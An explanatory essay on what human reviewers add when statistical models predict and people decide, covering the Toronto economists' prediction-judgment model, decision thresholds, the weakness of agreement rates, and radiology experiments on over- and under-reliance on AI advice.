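# What human reviewers contribute when models predict and people judge

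## The split between prediction and judgment, and how to test it

Hospitals, courts, banks, child-protection agencies and online platforms often divide a decision between a statistical model and a person. The model estimates an unknown fact about a case, such as whether a scan shows a tumour or a borrower will default. A person then weighs the estimate and decides. Engineers call this keeping a human in the loop, and many laws on automated decisions and many plans for controlling more capable AI systems assume that it works. That assumption rests on the idea that machines estimate well and people know what matters.

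Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, three economists at the University of Toronto, treat recent AI as a fall in the price of prediction, one of two inputs to decisions. They define prediction as using information one has to produce information one does not have. The other input is judgment, which they define more narrowly than in everyday speech, as deciding how good or bad each possible outcome of an action is. A radiologist who recognises a faint shadow as a tumour is predicting, even if the skill took many years to acquire. The radiologist uses judgment to decide how much worse a missed tumour is than a needless biopsy.

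### The economists' model

Textbook decision theory assumes that the payoffs of each action are known, so the only task is to find the action with the highest expected payoff. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) drops that assumption. In its example, a bank decides whether to accept a card transaction. If the bank knew that the transaction was fraudulent, it would refuse it. Because the bank is uncertain, it also needs to know how bad it is to turn away an honest customer and how bad it is to pay a thief, and somebody has to spend time and effort working that out.

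The formal version has two possible states of the world and two actions. The safe action yields S in both states. The risky action yields either R, which is more than S, or r, which is less, and the decision maker does not know in advance which of the two it yields in each state. Prediction reveals the state, and judgment reveals whether the risky action is better than the safe one in a given state.

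An invented example shows how prediction and judgment interact. Suppose the risky action pays R = 100 when it is right and r = 0 when it is wrong, while the safe action always pays S = 60. The two states are equally likely, and the risky action has an even chance of being right in each. With neither prediction nor judgment, the risky action is worth 50 on average, so the decision maker takes the safe action and gets 60. Perfect prediction alone leaves the average at 60, because the decision maker knows which state has arrived but not what the risky action pays there. Free judgment alone raises the average to 70, because a quarter of the time the risky action is right in both states and the decision maker can take it without knowing the state. With both, the average is 80.

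Judgment takes time, and the chapter's main result concerns how this delay affects the value of prediction. Agrawal and colleagues multiply the payoff by a factor between 0 and 1 that is smaller the longer a person needs to work out what an action is worth. With the numbers above, a factor below 0.75 means that thinking is not worth the delay even with a perfect prediction, so the prediction is worth nothing. From 0.75 to about 0.94, prediction and judgment are complements. Better judgment makes the prediction more valuable because the prediction spares the person from thinking about states that never arrive. Above about 0.94, thinking is so quick that a person without a prediction would be willing to think through both states. Prediction and judgment are then substitutes, and further improvement in judgment reduces what the prediction adds from 11.7 to 10. Agrawal and colleagues summarize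 the two as complements as long as judgment is not too difficult, which covers only the lower limit and omits the upper limit in their proposition.

Better prediction does not make every kind of judgment more valuable. *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) distinguishes between spotting a hidden opportunity, which makes the risky action better than it looked, and spotting a hidden cost, which makes it worse. Without predictions, people mostly choose the safe action, so they change their decision only if they spot a hidden opportunity. With good predictions, they choose the risky action far more often, and then only a hidden cost can change their minds. As models improve, the useful reviewers are therefore those who notice reasons not to take the risky action.

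The 2018 paper also explains why a reviewer might leave some cases unwatched, which can look like negligence. Suppose a reviewer is responsible for many kinds of case, and the more kinds they watch, the worse they become at noticing hidden costs in any one of them. The best policy is to watch the cases where judgment matters most and accept the machine's output in the rest. The reviewer keeps formal authority over every case, but the machine has what Agrawal and colleagues call real authority over the unwatched ones, including some that the reviewer, with their current ability, would have decided better. If cases that need judgment become more common, the reviewer narrows their attention further and leaves more cases to the machine.

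So rubber-stamping, which means approving a model's output without a check that could have changed the decision, can be a sensible use of limited attention. It doesn't always come from automation bias, the habit of giving a model's output more weight than its accuracy warrants. (The opposite habit, giving it too little weight, is called automation neglect.) If reviewers rubber-stamp to save attention and not because they trust the model too much, telling them to trust it less would do little good, but a smaller caseload might help.

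In a later paper, *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (2025), Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb show that in their model, people who get a better tool always put in less effort of their own. In their example of a doctor with a diagnostic AI, the combined diagnosis still improves, but the general model doesn't guarantee that. Under one standard set of assumptions, the lost effort exactly offsets the tool's help, so the success rate doesn't change and the only gain is saved labour. Which of these happens in a given clinic or court has to be measured.

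### Can judgment be written down?

People don't need to work alongside the machine when they can state their payoffs in advance, and often they can. According to the 2019 chapter, a self-driving car works because somebody already knows what the car should do in each situation and has programmed it to do so. Only the ability to recognise the situation was missing. The economists speculate that machines will take over the most common situations, where people know the right action, and also the rarest, where nobody knows it and a default will have to do. That would leave human judgment for situations that are frequent enough for a model to recognise but too infrequent for anyone to have worked out the right action beforehand.

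Machines can also learn judgment from examples. Each time a person steps in because of a hidden cost, the intervention becomes data, and with enough of these examples the machine can predict when a person would step in next. Agrawal and colleagues see three obstacles: some events are too rare to learn from, privacy keeps some relevant facts out of the data, and the people providing the examples have good reason to sabotage the training of their replacement. They also concede that their model assumes human judgment is always accurate, which psychologists would dispute.

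In their 2025 paper, Agrawal and colleagues favor keeping people involved. Full automation requires judgment to be fixed before the case arrives, so it misses what a person on the spot would have caught. Since a better tool also makes the person using it more productive, they conclude that progress in tools may make full automation less attractive. The argument depends on the person adjusting their judgment to the case, which their model assumes.

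All this work assumes that no machine can work out what people value. That assumption was reasonable in 2018 and is much weaker now. Developers train language models on people's approval and disapproval of the models' answers, and such a model can give a plausible account of how a frail patient might rank the outcomes of an operation. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that AI agents increasingly take over the judgment that the Toronto economists reserve for people. They think verification, the human time needed to check what a machine did and take responsibility for it, stays scarce. The cost of automating a task falls as computing power grows, while the cost of checking it depends on human hours, so the gap widens. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) keeps the older split but raises a similar worry that generative AI multiplies plausible documents while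 organisations still evaluate them by methods suited to a smaller volume. These are theoretical arguments and forecasts, but if they are right, a reviewer's main job is to catch errors rather than weigh outcomes.

### The decision threshold

When the decision is a plain yes or no, judgment comes down to one number. Let p be the probability that a patient has a disease. Let cFN be the cost of missing the disease (a false negative) and cFP the cost of treating a healthy person (a false positive). Doing nothing costs p × cFN on average. Acting costs (1 − p) × cFP. Acting is better when

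p × cFN > (1 − p) × cFP,

which rearranges to

p > cFP / (cFP + cFN).

The right-hand side is the decision threshold, the predicted probability above which one should act. If missing a disease is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), and the doctor should act on any probability above 10%. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two harms, so doubling both doesn't change it.

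The Toronto model contains the same formula. Once the decision maker knows that the risky action yields R in the good state and r in the bad one, while the safe action yields S, the risky action is worth taking when the probability of the good state is above (S − r)/(R − r). S − r is the loss from wrongly acting, and R − S is the gain missed by wrongly holding back. With the invented payoffs above, the threshold is 60%.

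We can also infer people's values from the level of risk at which they choose to act. *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a paper on evaluating medical tests, gives the example of a man who would accept a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were 20% or more and refuse it below that. His choice implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, even if he has never thought about it in these terms.

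Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived the probability threshold for acting given the consequences of any pair of errors, and showed that it can be right to act as if something were true when it is probably false. For example, a bank may rightly refuse a large card payment that is most likely honest. In Elkan's illustration, refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, refusing an honest one costs it $20 in annoyance, approving an honest one earns 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses the whole amount. The bank therefore needs a different threshold for each payment size, even though it uses the same model. It should refuse a $10 payment when the probability of fraud exceeds about 40%, a $100 payment at about 15%, and a $1,000 payment at about 4%.

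A tool that displays only "act" or "do not act" therefore already has the judgment built in. Its output is a recommendation, such as advice to a judge to release or detain a defendant, and it depends on a threshold that either somebody chose or the software set by default. Elkan points out that standard classifiers implicitly use a 50% threshold, which treats both errors as equally bad. A reviewer who sees only "act" cannot tell a patient at 12% from one at 95%. If the patients' own threshold is 20%, the first should go home and the second should not, but the reviewer cannot apply the patients' values without seeing the probability.

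*Development and external multicenter validation of a multimodal nomogram*, a prostate-cancer study, shows how much depends on the choice of threshold. Compared with a fixed rule based on a blood marker, the researchers' model avoided 44 biopsies at a threshold of 25% and missed no additional significant cancers. At 30%, it avoided 65 biopsies and missed six more significant cancers. Whether avoiding another 21 biopsies is worth missing six cancers is a judgment that can't be derived from the model's data. The researchers suggest that a higher threshold may suit patients who are keener than others to avoid a biopsy.

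The split appeals to people who design oversight because it seems to let an organisation use a model that predicts better than its staff without giving up the choice of what to aim for, and it leaves someone to answer for the result. It might also make the system safer, since a system that only predicts has no goals to pursue. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a system, called "Scientist AI". Its predictor has no stake in what its predictions bring about, and a surrounding program withholds an output when the predicted harm passes a threshold. The threshold comes from outside the predictor, so someone else still has to judge how much predicted harm is acceptable.

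### What a reviewer could add

Suppose a radiology report, of the sort Agrawal and colleagues quote, gives a mass in a patient's liver a 66.6% chance of being benign, a 33.3% chance of being malignant and a 0.1% chance of not being real. The software recommends a biopsy, but the doctor decides against it. This is an override, a human decision that departs from the model's recommendation. The doctor could have made it for any of several very different reasons.

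The patient may be old and ill, and may fear the procedure more than the disease. The doctor then accepts the 33.3% but applies a different threshold, and so contributes **values**. Or the doctor may know that another hospital sampled the same mass two years ago and found nothing wrong. This is **contextual information**, a fact about the case that the human has and the model does not, and it changes the probability itself. A doctor with no extra facts might see from the same image that the mass is a blur caused by the patient's breathing. This is **correction of a model error**, and it requires only that the person sometimes reads the image better than the model.

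**Responsibility** for the outcome differs from the reviewer's other contributions because it need not change any decision. The responsible person explains the choice to the patient, signs for it, and faces the complaint if it goes wrong. Writers on military AI have proposed keeping people in the system as moral agents or as fail-safes, and Catalini and colleagues expect the willingness to bear liability for machine output to become a valuable service. A responsible person who never changes a decision may still be useful, for instance to someone seeking redress, but does not make the decisions more accurate.

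An override can also be a plain mistake. All of these overrides look the same in the hospital's records, which show only that the software recommended a biopsy and the doctor declined. But they form different patterns across many cases. A doctor whose threshold is 20%, working with software set at 10%, will override it only for patients between 10% and 20%, and always in the same direction. Contextual information can lead a doctor to override even a prediction of 95%. When people correct the model's errors, accuracy improves even if researchers give the person and the model exactly the same information.

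The remedies also differ. If the reviewer contributes a stable difference in values, one discussion about the threshold could replace case-by-case review and would be more consistent. If the reviewer contributes a fact that the model lacks, the hospital can try to record that fact and add it to the model's inputs. Neither remedy works well for unusual facts or unusual patients, and finding out how often these occur among real overrides requires data.

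### Why agreement rates mislead

Organisations often try to show that their reviewers do real work by counting the cases in which reviewers depart from the model. The agreement rate, the share of cases in which the human's decision matches the model's output, is easy to compute but very weak evidence of what reviewers contribute. For example, a model might get 50 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases wrong.

| Reviewer | Overrides | Model errors corrected | Correct outputs spoiled | Errors left | Agreement rate |
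|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 100% |
| Overrides with skill | 40 | 30 | 10 | 30 | 96% |
| Overrides at random | 40 | about 2 | about 38 | about 86 | 96% |

The skilled and random reviewers have identical agreement rates, but the skilled reviewer removes two fifths of the errors. The random reviewer, who picks 40 files blindly and reverses them, corrects a real error only about one time in twenty and makes the system much worse than no review at all.

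In general, the number of errors left equals the model's errors plus the overrides minus twice the errors corrected. If the model makes 50 errors, 40 overrides can leave anywhere from 10 to 90. Overrides reduce the total only if more than half of them correct real errors. A manager who demands more overrides as proof of engagement has no assurance that they will meet this condition, and may well get reviewers who act like the third one.

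The top row is ambiguous too. A reviewer who approves everything unread has an agreement rate of 100%, and so does one who studies every file and finds that the model was right each time that week. Whatever the agreement rate, an evaluator cannot tell from it whether reviewers are rubber-stamping the model's output or reaching the same answers themselves. To detect rubber-stamping, the evaluator has to know what reviewers would have decided without the output, or add known errors to the queue and count how many they approve.

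Counting errors is a fair measure only if all errors are equally harmful. Suppose the model's 50 errors are 20 missed diseases and 30 false alarms, and a missed disease is nine times as harmful as a false alarm. If each false alarm counts as one unit of harm, the total is 210. A cautious reviewer who catches ten of the missed diseases and adds 40 false alarms raises the number of errors from 50 to 80 but lowers the total harm to 160.

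### Comparing the person, the model and both together

A proper test needs to measure accuracy on comparable cases for the person alone, the model alone, and the person with the model. Suppose the results are 85%, 95% and 92%. A study that compared only the person with and without the model would correctly report that AI assistance improved human decisions by seven points, while one that compared only the model with and without the person would correctly report that human review lowered accuracy by three points. Complementarity is a stricter standard than either study applies, because it requires the human and the model together to do better than either does alone. This pair doesn't meet it, since the model alone was more accurate.

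The relevant standard depends on what the organisation would do otherwise. If the law or the public would never accept the model deciding by itself, adding the model is worthwhile when the person and model together do better than the person alone. If the reviewer is there to make the model safer, the two together have to do better than the model alone.

The comparison should hold the cost of errors constant across all three. Medical statisticians do this with a measure called net benefit, which credits each disease found and subtracts the false alarms at a discount set by the threshold. At a threshold of 10%, as *Development and validation of prediction models for diabetic retinopathy* spells out, a false positive counts one-ninth as much as a true positive. Imagine 1,000 patients, 100 of them ill:

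- The doctor alone finds 80 of the ill and raises 90 false alarms, for a score of 80 − 10 = 70.
- The model alone finds 92 and raises 180, for a score of 72.
- Together they find 88 and raise 108, for a score of 76.

The pair is the best of the three by this measure, but the doctor alone makes the fewest errors, with 110 against 120 for the pair and 188 for the model. Whether the reviewer helped therefore depends on how serious each kind of error is. Plain accuracy treats all errors as equally serious, and studies that report it usually don't mention this assumption.

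Random assignment makes the comparison credible. If doctors choose when to consult the software, they may consult it on the hard cases, and it will then appear to make their judgments worse. In experiments with radiologists reading chest X-rays, researchers could control who saw the model's output and what else the radiologists knew about the patient. Researchers rarely have that much control in a working court or bank.

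### Outcomes that nobody sees

Even a well-designed comparison fails if the right answers are missing, and in many of the most important settings, the decision under study determines which outcomes anyone observes. A bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it lends the money, and a court learns whether a defendant would have fled only if the judge releases them. Statisticians call this the selective-labels problem.

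Suppose a loan officer approves 700 of 1,000 applicants, and the bank wants to know whether a credit model would have chosen better. The model would approve 600 of the same people, refuse the other 100, and lend instead to 100 whom the officer turned down. Of the 100 it would refuse, 20 defaulted. The bank doesn't know how many of the 100 it would add would have defaulted, because they never got loans. If the model's prediction of 10% for them is right, using the model would have prevented ten defaults. But the model was trained on people whom officers had approved, and this officer may have refused those 100 because of something in the interview that wasn't recorded in the file. If 30% of them would have defaulted, using the model would have caused ten more defaults. The bank can't tell from its records which rate is right, so it can't tell whether the officer used contextual information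 that the model lacked, which is what a human reviewer is supposed to contribute.

Researchers can partly get around this in several ways. In medicine, they can sometimes choose cases where later tests or a panel of experts will establish the truth whatever the doctor decides. A bank could lend to a random sample of the people it would normally refuse, if it is willing to accept the cost. Where cases reach decision makers more or less at random, researchers can also use differences in how strict those decision makers are. They take the loans that a lenient officer approved and let the model refuse the riskiest until the overall refusal rate matches a strict officer's. They then compare defaults among the remaining loans with defaults among those the strict officer approved. This works because the loans the model refuses were made, so their outcomes are on record. The method can test only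 a model that is stricter than the lenient officer, and it provides no evidence about applicants whom every officer refuses.

Sometimes the decision also changes the outcome. If a caseworker visits a family after a model flags a child as at risk, and no harm follows, the warning may have been false or the visit may have prevented the harm. The case file records no harm either way, so a model trained on such files will count correct warnings that led to prevention as false alarms.

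## Radiologists in experiments with right and wrong AI advice

Radiology suits controlled tests of human review. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) report an experiment with 227 professional radiologists and the chest X-rays of 324 past patients. They first circulated their results in 2023 and revised them in August 2026. (Nikhil Agarwal of MIT is a different person from Ajay Agrawal of Toronto.)

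### The chest X-ray experiment

The AI was CheXpert, a neural network from 2019 that produces a probability for each of a list of findings from the image alone. The researchers independently varied whether radiologists saw CheXpert's probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which included the treating doctor's note, vital signs and laboratory results. Radiologists therefore read images in four conditions, with neither addition, only the probabilities, only the history, or both. The history is contextual information because CheXpert has no access to it.

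For each finding, the radiologist gave a probability. If they had not ruled the finding out, they also said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main results concern airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lung that may be fluid, pus or blood) and cardiomediastinal abnormality (a problem with the heart or the central part of the chest).

Radiologists differ a lot in skill, so the researchers compared each radiologist's own readings under different conditions. Most of the radiologists (159) read 60 cases once, with 15 cases under each condition. Another 33, on the staff of a Vietnamese hospital group, read 60 cases under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same case. The remaining 35 read 50 cases first without the AI and then with it.

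Most chest findings have no definitive test, so the researchers used specialists' judgments as the right answers. Five chest specialists at Mount Sinai, each with at least ten years' experience, read every case with its clinical history. A finding counted as present if the average of their probability estimates was above 50%. This avoids the selective-labels problem because every patient has an answer, but "accuracy" in this experiment means agreement with five experts, who could all make the same mistake.

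### What the extra information changed

CheXpert ranked patients better than 78% of the radiologists did. Its AUC was 0.85, meaning that it gave a randomly chosen patient with a finding a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it 85% of the time. A formula that combined the radiologist's unaided probability with CheXpert's reached an AUC of 0.88, so the radiologists' estimates added useful information.

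The 78% figure depends on how the comparison is made. When the researchers replaced the five specialists with the average reading of the other participants, CheXpert beat only 43% of the radiologists. On the cases where the specialists' verdict was clear, it beat 61%. CheXpert was a competent reader by all of these measures, but the claim that it outperformed three quarters of radiologists is less secure when all three results are considered.

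Showing radiologists the AI's output didn't make them more accurate on average. With only the image, their probabilities differed from the standard by 0.226, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is complete confidence in the wrong answer. Adding the clinical history reduced this error by 0.009, or 4%. Adding the probabilities from CheXpert, the AI, raised it by 0.003, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change, and showing both together brought no extra benefit. Seeing the AI's output did move the radiologists' probabilities about 18% closer to it, and they took 4% longer.

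Participants who saw the patient's history did slightly better, but they were judged against specialists who had also seen it, which favours them. The benefit disappeared when the standard came from radiologists who had seen only the image. That standard can't measure what the history adds, though, so neither comparison shows how much the history helps.

Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, used the same data but scored yes-or-no answers across 15 findings. Accuracy rose from 90.09% to 90.61% with the AI, which removes about one error in twenty. Radiologists gained more if they were less accurate than others with the same calibration (how closely confidence matches actual accuracy), or better calibrated than others with the same accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues report that 48% of radiologists did better with the AI on the two main findings, about what one would expect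 if the average effect were zero.

The average hides large effects in both directions. When CheXpert gave a finding a probability below 20%, seeing that number made radiologists more accurate. When it gave a probability between 20% and 60%, seeing the number made their probability estimates and follow-up decisions worse. The AI also seemed to improve the performance of radiologists who had been unsure on their own and to worsen that of radiologists who had been confident that nothing was there.

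That last pattern is less certain than the one by AI score. A radiologist's readings vary from day to day even without an AI. After a reading that is almost exactly right, the next will usually be a little worse, and after an undecided reading, the next will usually be a little better. Grouping cases by the unaided reading can therefore make the AI seem to hurt confident radiologists and help unsure ones even if it has no effect. Grouping by CheXpert's score avoids this problem because the score is the same every time.

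### Two mistakes in combining evidence

More information can't hurt someone who uses it correctly, so the harm from uncertain AI scores needs an explanation. The researchers' model starts from odds: the probability that a finding is present divided by the probability that it is absent. A radiologist at 50% has odds of 1. New evidence should multiply the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often that evidence turns up in patients with the finding than in patients without it. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and the model puts a weight on each part:

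log(final odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's output) + d × log(odds from own reading)

Correct reasoning has b = 1 and d = 1 and uses the right likelihood ratio. Because the radiologist has already used the image, that ratio should measure how much the AI's output adds for patients whose images look like this one, which can be very different from how much it adds for patients in general.

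In this model, automation neglect means setting b below d. A radiologist can also err by using the likelihood ratio for patients in general, which treats the AI's output and their own reading as independent evidence even though both come from the same X-ray. This amounts to double counting, and the researchers call it signal dependence neglect.

They estimated the weights using data from the 68 radiologists who had assessed the same patients with and without the AI. They trained a separate algorithm to predict the specialists' verdict from the radiologists' unaided probabilities and CheXpert's, which approximates what a perfect reasoner would conclude from both. Then they compared its predictions with what the radiologists reported after seeing the AI's output. The version of the model with double counting fit far better than the versions without it, and gave b = 0.26 and d = 0.88.

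Double counting is the firmer of the two results. In one check, the researchers first adjusted each unaided probability to match how often the finding was really present. The version with double counting still fit best, but the weights were 0.60 for the AI and 0.64 for the radiologists' own judgment. By these estimates, radiologists gave the AI almost as much weight as themselves and made too little use of both. The researchers had registered the experiment in advance, but not this part of the analysis.

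Automation neglect alone can't explain why some readings got worse. A radiologist who gives full weight to their own reading and too little to the AI still adjusts their estimate in the right direction, but not far enough. If the AI changes their decision, a perfect reasoner would have changed it too, whereas double counting can move their estimate in the wrong direction.

### A worked example of double counting

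In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 200 are ill. X-rays show a hazy patch in 160 of the ill patients and 160 of the 800 healthy ones. A radiologist who sees the patch should put the probability of illness at 50%.

Suppose first that the AI detects the patch and nothing else, so it also gives these patients 50%. Its output adds no information, so the right answer is still 50%. A radiologist who treats the output as independent evidence counts the patch twice. They reason that this score is four times as common among the ill as among the healthy, multiply the odds by four, and arrive at 80%. If they give the AI the estimated weight of 0.26, the error is smaller, but they still arrive at 59%.

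Suppose a better AI also picks up other features of the image. It gives 60 patients a score of 30%, and 18 of them are ill, so the score is accurate.

| Patients | Ill | Healthy | Share ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Patch visible | 160 | 160 | 50% |
| AI score of 30% | 18 | 42 | 30% |
| Patch visible and AI score of 30% | 16 | 32 | 33% |

For a patient with the patch and an AI score of 30%, the correct probability of illness is 33%. The score should lower the radiologist's estimate from 50%, because most patients with such a patch would have scored higher. But 30% is also above the 20% for patients in general, so a radiologist who double-counts treats it as further evidence of illness. Their estimate rises to 63% if they give the AI full weight, and to about 53% if they give it a weight of 0.26. A radiologist who understood the overlap but gave the AI the same low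 weight would lower their estimate to about 46%, which is still too high but closer to correct than 50%.

Agarwal and colleagues found this pattern in their data. When CheXpert's score was between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their probabilities on average, whereas a perfect reasoner would have lowered them. The researchers also sorted the readings by what double counting should do to each:

- In 22.5% of readings, it should push the radiologist the wrong way. Seeing the AI's output increased the distance from the standard by 0.042.
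- In 52.4%, it should push the radiologist the right way but possibly too far. The distance increased by 0.032.
- In 25.1%, it should push the radiologist the right way without overshooting. The distance fell by 0.095.

These effects, weighted by their shares of the readings, average about 0.002. This average is close to zero because a large gain in a quarter of the readings offset smaller losses in the rest.

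### How radiologists weigh the two errors

The experiment measured judgment in the economists' sense as well as prediction, because each radiologist gave both a probability and a recommendation. From these, the researchers could estimate the probability at which a radiologist starts to recommend follow-up. They could then use the threshold formula to infer how bad that radiologist considers a false alarm compared with a missed finding.

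For the two main findings, the median estimate is that radiologists treat a false alarm as about half as bad as a miss, which implies a decision threshold of about 33%. A quarter of the estimates imply a threshold of 21% or less, and another quarter imply 56% or more. Two radiologists who agree that a patient has a 40% chance of an airspace opacity may therefore give opposite recommendations even if neither misread the image. This weighting also depends on the finding. Across all findings in the experiment, the median estimate is that radiologists treat a false alarm as about 1.5 times as bad as a miss.

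Some of what looks like diagnostic error may therefore be a difference in values. Participants recommended follow-up in 31% of cases, though only about 15% were positive by the specialists' standard, and their recommendations matched the standard 73% of the time. Among radiologists who had the history but not the AI, probability estimates matched the standard about 81% of the time when converted to yes-or-no answers at a 50% cutoff. A cautious radiologist who recommends follow-up at a 30% probability will often disagree with a standard based on a 50% cutoff, and an evaluator who scores only the recommendation will count each disagreement as a mistake.

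These estimates take the reported probabilities at face value, so a radiologist who habitually reports numbers that are too high will appear to have a high threshold. The participants' instructions also acknowledged that radiologists don't usually make the treatment decision. The model gives each radiologist a single weight per finding, so it can't show whether anyone adjusted to a particular patient, which is the kind of judgment that would need a person reviewing the case. It captures only stable differences between doctors, which a shared threshold would remove.

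### Leaving cases to the person or to the AI

If radiologists combine the evidence badly, always giving them the AI's output may be a poor use of it. Agarwal and colleagues worked out which cases should go to the AI alone, the radiologist alone, or the radiologist with the AI, sorting the cases only by CheXpert's score. They assumed that each human reading cost $10 and the AI cost nothing, and they counted a false alarm as half as bad as a miss.

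Whether the AI or a radiologist should decide a case depends on how much a missed finding costs. For airspace opacity, if a miss costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. As the cost rises, radiologists should decide more cases, up to 51%, most of them without seeing the AI's output. A doctor assisted by AI is rarely the best choice, although most hospitals and regulators favour that combination.

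When CheXpert's score is very low, seeing it improves the radiologist's reading, but the AI alone is even more accurate. When the score is uncertain, the radiologist is more accurate than the AI, and seeing the score makes the radiologist less accurate. As a result, the two together outperform either one alone in few cases. Radiologists who reasoned perfectly would never need to work without the AI, but with a miss costing $10,000, the AI alone would still decide 21% of cases, because reviewing them would take the radiologist's time without changing the decision.

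The gains from sorting look substantial. Unassisted radiologists spent 2.8 minutes per patient and made errors equivalent to about 12 missed findings per 100 cases. The best division of cases reduces those errors and saves $4.90 of radiologist time per case. But the calculation covers one finding at a time. Automating the search for airspace opacity saves much less time if a doctor has to open the image anyway to check for a broken rib. Doctors who know they are getting only the uncertain cases may also read them differently.

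Hospitals could apply part of this policy by hiding the AI's output when the AI is uncertain. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that withholding uncertain predictions reduced the harm from wrong advice but led to more missed cases.

Radiologists could also report first, and a formula could then combine their probability with the model's. Agarwal and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.88 this way. This reverses the usual arrangement, because the person supplies a prediction and the formula determines how much weight it gets. The researchers did not test the method with radiologists who knew about it, and they warn that people might change what they report to influence the result.

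### Wrong suggestions in mammography

An earlier experiment appeared to show the opposite problem, too much trust in the AI. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, a standard classification that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists believed an AI was suggesting the categories, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

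| Radiologists | Correct after a right suggestion | Correct after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists had more than 15 years of practice on average, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. Experience helped, but even this group got fewer than half of the cases right when the AI had labelled them wrongly.

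Copying every suggestion would have scored 70% on the last 40 mammograms, but the radiologists didn't simply copy. If the percentages in the table apply to those 40, the very experienced group scored about 71% overall and the inexperienced group about 62%, so the inexperienced group would have done better by copying everything. They accepted most of the wrong suggestions and rejected about a fifth of the correct ones.

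The experiment had no unaided readings, so nobody knows how many of the 12 mislabelled mammograms the radiologists would have got right on their own. Without that baseline, automation bias can look much more severe than it is, because cases that are hard for a model are often hard for people too. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports 120 diagnoses in which pathologists saw a wrong AI output. Their final diagnosis matched that output in 93, but in 81 of those the same pathologists had already been wrong without the AI. In the other 12, they had switched from a right answer to a wrong one. Across the whole study, 477 diagnoses went from wrong to right.

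A newer mammography study does have an unaided baseline, and its readers did much worse with wrong AI advice than with none. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the English breast screening programme read 60 cases without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial tool. Fourteen of the cases were cancers that the tool had missed. The median reader caught 71% of these without the tool and 39% with it. Eye-tracking showed that readers also fixated on points in these images slightly less often with the tool, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47.

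Readers did better with the tool even on healthy patients it had wrongly marked as suspicious, correctly clearing 39% of them, compared with 21% on their own. The likely reason is that the tool displays a score with each mark, and a low score may have reassured readers who would otherwise have worried. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy case with three marks, scored 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm without the tool, and only two did with it. The exact figures call for caution because the study had only ten readers, used deliberately difficult cases, and always introduced the AI in the second round.

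Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, led another small study, in which six radiologists read 200 mammograms with AI recommendations. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the recommendations by one category. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that the radiologists followed 36% of the altered recommendations when they saw the AI's advice before deciding. When they saw it only after making their own reading, they still changed their answer to match in 34% of cases. Both rates fell by roughly half when the researchers added heatmaps of the image areas behind each recommendation, but the heatmaps always came in the last of three rounds, after the radiologists had read the same cases twice.

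The order of reading made little difference in that study. Pesapane's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* gives the common advice to form one's own reading before opening the AI's output, as the easiest protection against anchoring on it. His own team's figures suggest that this protection is small.

It also isn't clear that automation is the cause. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but some of it was labeled as coming from an AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy regardless of its label.

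### Too little weight or too much

The chest X-ray experiment found that radiologists gave the AI too little weight, while the mammogram studies seem to show that they gave it too much. These results are compatible, largely because the researchers measured different things. Agarwal and colleagues compared radiologists' decisions with those of a perfect reasoner across all cases, and Dratsch and colleagues compared radiologists' accuracy after right and wrong AI suggestions.

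Radiologists can become less accurate after wrong AI suggestions without trusting the AI too much. Suppose a radiologist is right 80% of the time and an AI 90%, and nothing indicates which cases either of them gets wrong. The radiologist's best policy is to adopt the AI's answer every time. That raises their overall accuracy to 90% but lowers it to zero on the cases the AI gets wrong. Even a radiologist who gives the AI only a quarter of the weight it deserves will do slightly worse when it is wrong. To tell whether a reviewer trusts a model too much, one has to know how often the model is right and whether the reviewer could have spotted its errors.

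The radiologists in the 2023 experiment had reason to expect few errors. After ten correct suggestions out of ten, a simple statistical rule for someone with no other information puts the chance that the next one is correct at 11 in 12. The researchers then made 30% of the suggestions wrong, with nothing on the screen to indicate the change. CheXpert's errors were the model's own mistakes, not planted ones, and many came with a mid-range probability, which at least hinted at doubt. Trust also changes with use. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) studied a hospital system where radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings at first and 12% by the second year.

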